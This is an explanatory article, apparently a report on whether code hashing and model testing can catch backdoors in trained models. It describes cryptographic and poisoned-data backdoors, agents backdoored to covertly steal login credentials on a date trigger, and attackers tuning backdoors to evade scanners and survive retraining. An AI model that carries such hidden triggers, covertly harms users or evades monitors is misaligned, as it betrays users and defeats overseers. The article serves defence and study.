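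where $h$ is the original model. To get a loan approved, the trainer sets $y$ to the value that means approval, signs $(w, y)$ with the secret key and writes the signature into unimportant digits of the application.

An auditor who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference between the two models. An auditor with the weights could not find an input on which they disagree either, but might recognise the signature checker, so the backdoor is not white-box undetectable. Seeing other people's altered applications does not help anyone forge a new one. As a simple defence, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues suggest randomising the digits that could hold a signature before the input reaches the model. This works only if the defender knows which digits those are.

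Unmodified SGD would not create a signature checker from ordinary data, but it could preserve one that was in the starting weights. The checker stays off on ordinary inputs, and with common types of neuron its weights then have a gradient of zero. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that any network can be made immune to gradient descent by putting three copies of it side by side and taking a majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy and cannot change the answer, so every gradient is zero. The proof does not cover weight decay, which shrinks weights whatever their gradients are.

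### A backdoor hidden in the random numbers

Their second construction bears more directly on hash checks, because the dishonest trainer runs the correct training code on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. It applies to a method called random Fourier features. The model has one hidden layer with $m$ units and classifies an input $x$ by the sign of a weighted sum of cosines:

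$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

The program draws each vector $g_i$ from a normal distribution and each $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then keeps them fixed and trains only the weights $w_i$. The notation $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results.

The trainer picks a secret vector $s$ and draws the $g_i$ so that every $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $s$ to an input then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-turns:

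$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x + s\rangle + b_i)\big) = \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i) + (2k_i+1)\pi\big) = -\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)$$

For example, if $\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i$ is 0.1 and $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ is 2.5, the cosine changes from 0.81 to −0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the model's answer flips, whatever weights the honest training found. The lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe a variant in which $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ is a whole number instead of a whole number plus a half. The cosines then stay the same, so two very different inputs get the same output.

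To someone who doesn't know $s$, the tampered vectors look normally distributed. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient test that could distinguish them from normally distributed vectors would also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be hard. If those problems are hard, the backdoor is white-box undetectable, even if the trainer reveals all the random numbers. A replay of the training run with those numbers would match the record exactly.

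The proof covers only models whose hidden layer is random and stays fixed, whereas SGD and Adam normally train every layer. The paper has a similar result, under a different assumption, for one-hidden-layer networks with ReLU units, a very common type of neuron. It leaves open whether either backdoor would survive further training that changed the random layer.

### How practical the hidden randomness is

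In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the second construction with two standard Python libraries. Their main test used inputs of 64 numbers, 1,200 cosine units and a key that changed 10 of the 64 numbers. The backdoored model's accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. The key flipped 87% of predictions at first, and over 99.8% after the researchers corrected a parameter. Six statistical comparisons of the backdoored model with a clean one found no difference.

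Collins and colleagues acknowledge that these models were too small for the lattice assumption to provide much security, so a purpose-built attack might find the key. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives further training.

They also found that a random fake key flipped about 49% of predictions, which makes the backdoor look less valuable. If fake keys work independently of one another, someone who could query the model but didn't have the real key would need about two attempts on average to flip a given answer, while the real key works the first time.

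In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) similarly criticize the 2022 construction, saying that an efficient attacker without the key can outperform the person who has it. Their construction also tampers only with random numbers, but it covers deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers to $m$. The later layers can be trained in any way that keeps them from stretching or shrinking distances too much.

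The key lets its owner change any input substantially while the output barely changes. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can do this nearly as well, and the owner's advantage grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$. When $m$ is much smaller than $n$, no test can reliably detect the tampering, however much computing power it uses. But the first layer still has to stay fixed, so the result does not apply to a language model trained in the usual way.

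Two other papers cover backdoors in ordinary image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) deals with pre-trained networks with many layers, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes backdoors made by amplifying directions that a trained network already uses to separate classes. The second paper only conjectures that its backdoors are white-box undetectable. Both papers matter most to people who fine-tune a downloaded model.

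### Poisoned documents

Attackers who can add to the training data do not need any of these techniques. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The number of documents needed hardly rose with model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The backdoor in the main experiments only made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, so the result may not hold for more complicated behaviour.

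### Committing to the inputs before drawing the seed

Supporters of hashing can reply that most of these inputs are also files, so a team can hash the dataset, the settings and any downloaded weights along with the code. Seeds need a different check, because a hash would show that a seed had not changed but not whether its author had chosen it fairly.

Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to supply trustworthy random numbers. The customer can provide them, the trainer can prove that they were drawn correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest. The joint method could work like this:

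1. The trainer, the customer and perhaps an outside auditor each choose a long random number and publish its hash.
2. The trainer publishes hashes of the code, the settings, the dataset and any downloaded weights.
3. The participants reveal their numbers and check them against the published hashes. They join the numbers end to end and hash the result to get a shared value $R$.
4. The training program derives a separate seed for each purpose by hashing $R$ together with a label, such as "starting weights" or "data order, epoch 3".

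Nobody can predict $R$ at the second step unless all the participants collude. A trainer who knew $R$ earlier could arrange the files in the dataset so that the shuffle produced the batches they wanted. Deriving the seeds from $R$ also prevents a trainer from choosing the vectors $g_i$ to fit a secret key.

The last participant to reveal a number can work out $R$ before the others and refuse to continue if they dislike it. One refusal gives them a choice between two values, which helps them very little, but unlimited restarts would let them search for a useful seed. The participants should therefore log every abandoned attempt and limit the number of restarts. The common practice of training with several seeds and keeping the best model should be logged and limited in the same way.

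Checking the derived values takes little compute because it needs no training. An auditor can regenerate the starting weights and sample order from $R$ and compare hashes. The participants must agree on the exact generator, because different versions can produce different numbers from the same seed.

The optimizer's state is zero at the start of a new run, which is also easy to check. After that, the program can hash each checkpoint as it saves it, store the hash where an intruder cannot change it, and hash the checkpoint again when the run resumes to see whether the hashes match. In the Adam example, this check would have exposed the altered averages before the first new step.

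### Gaps that the commitments leave

Published hashes identify the inputs the trainer promised to use. Showing that the run used them requires evidence from the run itself, such as a replay of some recorded steps. Hashing a checkpoint also doesn't prove that it is untampered, because a compromised machine can alter the checkpoint before hashing it.

Honest teams also choose part of the data order deliberately, for instance by saving their best text for the end of training. A shared seed can determine the shuffling within each stage, but somebody still has to decide which data goes into each stage.

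A downloaded model may also already contain a backdoor, and the dataset may include 250 poisoned documents. In either case, the committed hashes would still match.

Even so, restricting an attacker to the data makes a backdoor harder to hide in one respect. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. Kaneko proves that a defender with as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that sets off the backdoor. This requires the starting weights, settings and random choices to be independent of the trigger, and a shared seed ensures this for the random choices.

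The proof is that the attacker's training procedure learned the rule from labelled examples, so the defender can learn it by running the same procedure on their own examples. A rule too hard for the defender to learn this way was also too hard for the attacker to plant. Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights were consistent with this. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the text, both the attack and the reconstruction succeeded. When it depended on a cryptographically hard rule, neither did better than chance.

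The result does not cover poisoned inputs that an attacker has optimized to fit a secret trigger, or backdoors already present in downloaded weights. The defender also needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and Kaneko notes that full access to the model's weights does not by itself provide them.

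## Whether testing the finished model could replace checks on the code

A poisoned document, a rigged starting weight or a malicious hook can plant a backdoor without altering the optimizer's file, but each does so by changing the finished weights. A reliable test of those weights, or of the behaviour they produce, would therefore catch a backdoor planted by any method, including one nobody has thought of yet.

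Testing also suits people who never see the training run. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that many organizations get models from outside suppliers or public sites and know little about the data and software behind them. These organizations cannot hash an optimizer that ran on somebody else's machine, but they can examine the model's weights.

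### The TrojAI programme

Reese and colleagues wrote the final report of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors that began in 2020. IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, funded the programme. The evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged in size from simple malware classifiers to language models with nine billion weights.

Research teams received some of the models for practice and submitted their detectors as software. NIST then ran the detectors on hidden models, without an internet connection, so nobody could inspect the test models by hand. Teams could resubmit about every 12 hours and tune their detectors to the scores, so the evaluators kept another set of models to check for such tuning.

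The main measure was AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0, and guessing scores 0.5.

In a language-model round in 2024, four teams reached 1.0. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test set had only 12 models. If six had backdoors, a detector that misses one backdoor in ten would still catch all six more than half the time. The evaluators had also made every model by fine-tuning a public one, which Reese and colleagues say makes detection much easier. Every trigger worked at least 95% of the time, and on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the same four detectors varied widely and the worst did little better than guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, however, less reliable triggers lowered the median AUC by less than 0.05.

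False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Clean models learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector can mistake a shortcut for a planted trigger. Many detectors also worked well only on the kind of model they were built for. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because there are too many possible inputs to search. Newer methods avoid part of that problem.

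### Reconstructing the trigger

A scanner can search an image classifier directly for a trigger. Neural Cleanse, an early example, looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the model assign it to a given class, and repeats this for every class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, that change is probably a trigger.

Text is harder because a token cannot change gradually. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible five-token triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid most of this search by exploiting the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples they learned from. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, works as follows:

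1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write freely, 510 times with different sampling settings. Poisoned examples often appear in the output.
2. It finds pieces of text that keep recurring.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the piece almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what it writes without the piece.

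The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, which has 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The models had up to eight billion weights. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, with no false alarms. AI News reports that 13 clean models were tested. A scanner that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would flag none of 13 about half the time, so its true false-alarm rate is uncertain. Detection was harder when the backdoor made the model write insecure code instead of a fixed sentence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner then found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models.

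The tester does not need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour in advance. However, the scanner is designed for fixed trigger phrases and for backdoors learned from poisoned text. If a tampered optimizer applies weight changes that the attacker worked out by training a copy of the model on poisoned text, the finished model would probably contain the memorised examples too. But if the attacker edited the weights by hand, there might be no poisoned text to recover.

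Triggers that depend on meaning are also difficult to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the first step of the Microsoft scanner on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 free outputs was related to it. Qin, Hua and colleagues had the advantage of knowing the bad behaviour and looked for what triggers it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

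### Inspecting weights and activations

Khilar's method finds triggers without running the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of the original public model from those of the fine-tuned one, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. Ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens more than others, so the method compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens.

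The method named a correct token in all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with roughly 360 million weights each. Khilar then tried to defeat it:

| What the attacker did | Triggers recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing special | 14 of 14 |
| Left the early layers, which the test normally reads, unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Left them unchanged at first, then trained them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Left more layers unchanged, then filled them with noise or a clean model's weights | 0 of 16 |
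| Trained the model to score low on the test | 0 of 8 |

Training against the test cost the attacker nothing. The backdoor still worked every time, and clean accuracy did not change.

Weight inspection also tends to get worse as models grow. Khilar cites another method whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with seven billion. Khilar's own method examines the difference between a fine-tuned model and the original, which would include any change a tampered optimizer made during fine-tuning, but a model trained from scratch has no original to subtract.

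Other methods examine activations, the internal values a model computes while it processes an input. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of these values to predict whether a backdoor is about to act. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes with an AUC above 0.99, some built without examples of the trigger. The TrojAI evaluators' probes averaged 0.998 when the bad output came immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later.

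*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.987 to 0.992 on a model with eight billion weights. Its method does not rely on activation patterns, and it also worked on a model built to evade detectors that do.

These figures measure how well a method recognises an input that contains the trigger. The methods are therefore useful for flagging such inputs while a model is in use. Before release, however, a tester who doesn't know the trigger may have no such input to test.

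### Probing behaviour

Ordinary benchmarks can miss a backdoor. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents with four and eight billion weights to steal the user's login credentials whenever the system date was in 2026. The agents did so on at least 99.6% of requests with that date and never mentioned it in their replies. On 18 benchmarks, the larger agents' average scores were within 0.6 points of the original model's. Safety and factuality benchmarks could not separate the backdoored agents from ones fine-tuned without a backdoor, because benchmarks average over ordinary use and the backdoor acts only when triggered.

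Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, worked better. At a temperature of 2.0, the backdoored agents attempted the theft on 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger. The models without the backdoor never did in 12,000 trials. But the testers recognised the malicious command because they had written it. Someone looking for an unknown behaviour would need a general way to tell harmful commands from harmless ones.

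*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a test that needs no access to the weights. The test repeatedly feeds a model's output back as its next input and checks whether the backdoor appears. Across six models, it found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, with two false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean models. If these rates applied independently to each round, 100 rounds would expose about 89% of backdoored models but raise a false alarm on about 16% of clean ones.

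### Attackers who know the tests

Attackers can download a published scanner and adjust a backdoor until it passes, whereas knowing how a hash check works does not help them.

Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a backdoor of the kind the Microsoft scanner looks for. If the scanner detects such backdoors at a rate of 36 in 41 and raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers the team's estimate to about 1.3%. If the attacker has already tested the backdoor against the scanner, a clean result may hardly lower the estimate.

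Rahaman and colleagues tested three defences, Neural Cleanse, STRIP and Fine-Pruning, on the WaNet backdoors that their extension had amplified. STRIP blends each input with other images and flags the input if the model's answer hardly changes. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that ordinary images rarely activate.

| Defence | Measure | Clean models | Models with amplified WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Triggered images flagged | 11–15% | 12–16% |
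| Neural Cleanse | Anomaly score (2 or more is suspicious) | 1.1–1.4 | 1.1–1.4 |
| Fine-Pruning | Attack success rate afterwards | 2.0–2.4% | 97.6–98.3% |

WaNet's designers built it to evade these three defences, and Rahaman and colleagues say their results match those in the original WaNet paper. Amplification therefore made the WaNet backdoor neither easier nor harder to detect. It also did not make BadNet, whose trigger is a visible white square, harder to detect.

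BAIT, a scanner for language models, missed the backdoors that make a model answer a question with a secret codeword. In one case it gave the clean model a higher suspicion score than the backdoored one. BAIT looks for long, predictable responses, but a codeword is a single word.

### Testing a model the way it will run

The backdoors in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* appear only after the user turns on a genuine speed-up. With one on, seven language models with one to eight billion weights gave the attacker's answer for between 62% and 95% of triggered inputs on average, depending on the type of speed-up. The strongest of three defences reduced this to at most 2%.

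A tester who runs the model only in standard mode could therefore find nothing wrong. The team needs to test with the same software, settings and number format that the finished product uses, and repeat the tests when any of these change. The testing software must be trustworthy too, since a malicious package could give a scanner false results.

### Why the undetectability proofs do not settle the question

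The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues provably escape every efficient test, under standard cryptographic assumptions. But this guarantee covers only backdoors built the way the proof requires. An attacker who instead trains the model on poisoned text may leave memorised examples and unusual weight changes that a scanner could find. Khilar points out that the proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights, and cites Kaneko's argument that backdoors learned from poisoned data are easier to reconstruct.

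A tampered optimizer makes this distinction less reassuring, because it can write any weights the attacker chooses. It could in principle install one of the provably undetectable backdoors, but the victim chooses the network's design, and the known constructions do not cover a language model trained in the usual way.

The proofs also concern tests of the model itself, not checks on its actions, and a backdoor causes harm only through those actions. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command before the agent runs it. It caught every attempted theft without needing to know the trigger, and it raised false alarms on 1.73% of legitimate commands. They tested it on only one malicious command, so how well it would catch others is unknown.

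### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Retraining every model on clean data as a precaution may not remove backdoors, so a team would still need a way to detect them. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors in language models survived further training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to make it misbehave. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour better.

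Some specialised methods do better. TrojAI scored them by a measure called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair cuts ASR from 100% to 10% and lowers clean accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. On image classifiers, simple pruning scored 0.52, and a method that corrects suspicious activations scored 0.97. The second method had learned from other backdoored models and examples of their triggers, which a defender facing a new attack might not have.

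For language models, *BackFlush* (2026) reports cutting the attack success rate from 95–99% to below 1% for triggers made of typos, repeated words, phrases or patterns. But measuring that rate requires the trigger, so a team that doesn't know the trigger can't directly check whether retraining removed the backdoor. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem.

Clean training meant to remove a backdoor could instead activate it. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor triggered by fine-tuning itself.

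Fine-tuning on clean data may not remove a backdoor if the training software is compromised. Rahaman and colleagues found that their codeword backdoors survived five epochs of clean fine-tuning and began to fade only at ten. They argue that a compromised runtime could put the backdoor back at the end of the clean training. A tampered optimizer could do the same at its last step. The team would therefore need to retrain on a separate machine with software it had checked independently, so it would still have to verify the optimizer's code.
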